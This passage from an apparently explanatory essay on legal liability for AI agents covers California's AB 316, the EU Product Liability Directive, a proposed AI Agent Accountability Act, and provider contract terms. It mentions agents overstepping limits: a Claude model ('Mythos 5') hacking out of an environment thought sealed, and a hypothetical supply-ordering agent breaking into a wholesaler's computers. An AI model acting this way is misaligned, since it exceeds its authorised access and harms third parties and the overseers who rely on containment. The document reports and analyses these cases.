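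Under California's AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The Legislature passed the bill in 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (EPIC, *California Tech Legislation Roundup*).

The law still lets a defendant dispute what caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or show that someone else was partly at fault. If one of the affected organisations sued Anthropic in California, the company could not argue in its defence that Claude had acted on its own, but it could present evidence of Irregular's share of the fault. Foreseeability may become the main dispute in such cases. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for legislators, notes that learning systems can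 behave in ways their developers could not foresee, and that courts may struggle to apply traditional ideas of blame to them.

Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, an injured person does not have to prove carelessness, but must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive counts software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law.

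Suppose a household robot gives an elderly man a double dose of his heart tablets and he falls ill. He would not have to find out whether the robot had the wrong objective or a wrong belief about the first dose. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect if he shows that one is likely but the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult.

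Manufacturers keep some defences. One is that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict it. A developer using this defence could cite the difficulty of finding misalignment before release, but it would have to show that nobody, including people outside the company, knew enough to find it. The directive would do little for victims like those of the Claude incidents, because it compensates individuals, not companies.

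### Whose recklessness

On October 1, 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, announced a bill to close the gap in the hacking laws. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, operators would be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to provide reasonable safeguards. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either group.

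The AI Agent Accountability Act would hold people and companies to account rather than the agents themselves, as Nissenbaum and Kroll would want. Its test for developers depends on what they knew and did, not on the agent's goals. Anthropic could hardly deny knowing that its models could hack, since it was running tests to measure that ability. The dispute would be over whether the safeguards were reasonable, given that monitoring was limited and both companies wrongly thought the environment was sealed.

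The test for operators is less clear. MeriTalk's summary refers to an agent that recklessly causes damage, while Hawley's newspaper article refers to users who recklessly deploy agents. In law, recklessness usually means that someone knew of a risk and took it anyway. A court that had to establish this about an agent would face the question that Anthropic's researchers could not settle about Mythos 5. Establishing what the operator knew when they switched the agent on would be much easier.

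The bill had not become law by November 9, when Dickinson Wright discussed what would happen if it passed. President Trump has repeatedly rejected proposals for more AI regulation.

### Contracts that move the cost

Companies can also settle in advance who will pay. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest providers, which it does not name, has updated its commercial terms to make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

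Such terms normally bind only the people who agreed to them. Suppose a clinic buys an agent to order its supplies, and the agent breaks into a wholesaler's computers to check its stock. The wholesaler has signed nothing with the provider, so it may be able to sue both the provider and the clinic. But if the clinic pays, the terms may prevent it from recovering the money from the provider. The EU directive forbids companies to exclude their liability to an injured person by contract. However, a small business like the clinic could not use the directive to recover its own losses.

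There is a case for making the customer pay. The clinic decided to use an agent, gave it passwords and chose how closely to watch it. A customer who bears no risk may be careless about those decisions. The provider also cannot know what every customer will connect its model to.

But the clinic knows less about the agent than the provider does, which puts it at a disadvantage on what LaCroix calls the information axis. It cannot read the training records, rerun the agent with altered evidence or compare it with an earlier version, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. It can take away the agent's passwords or stop using the agent. If the agent broke in because of how the provider trained it, the clinic would be held responsible for a fault that only the provider could find and correct.
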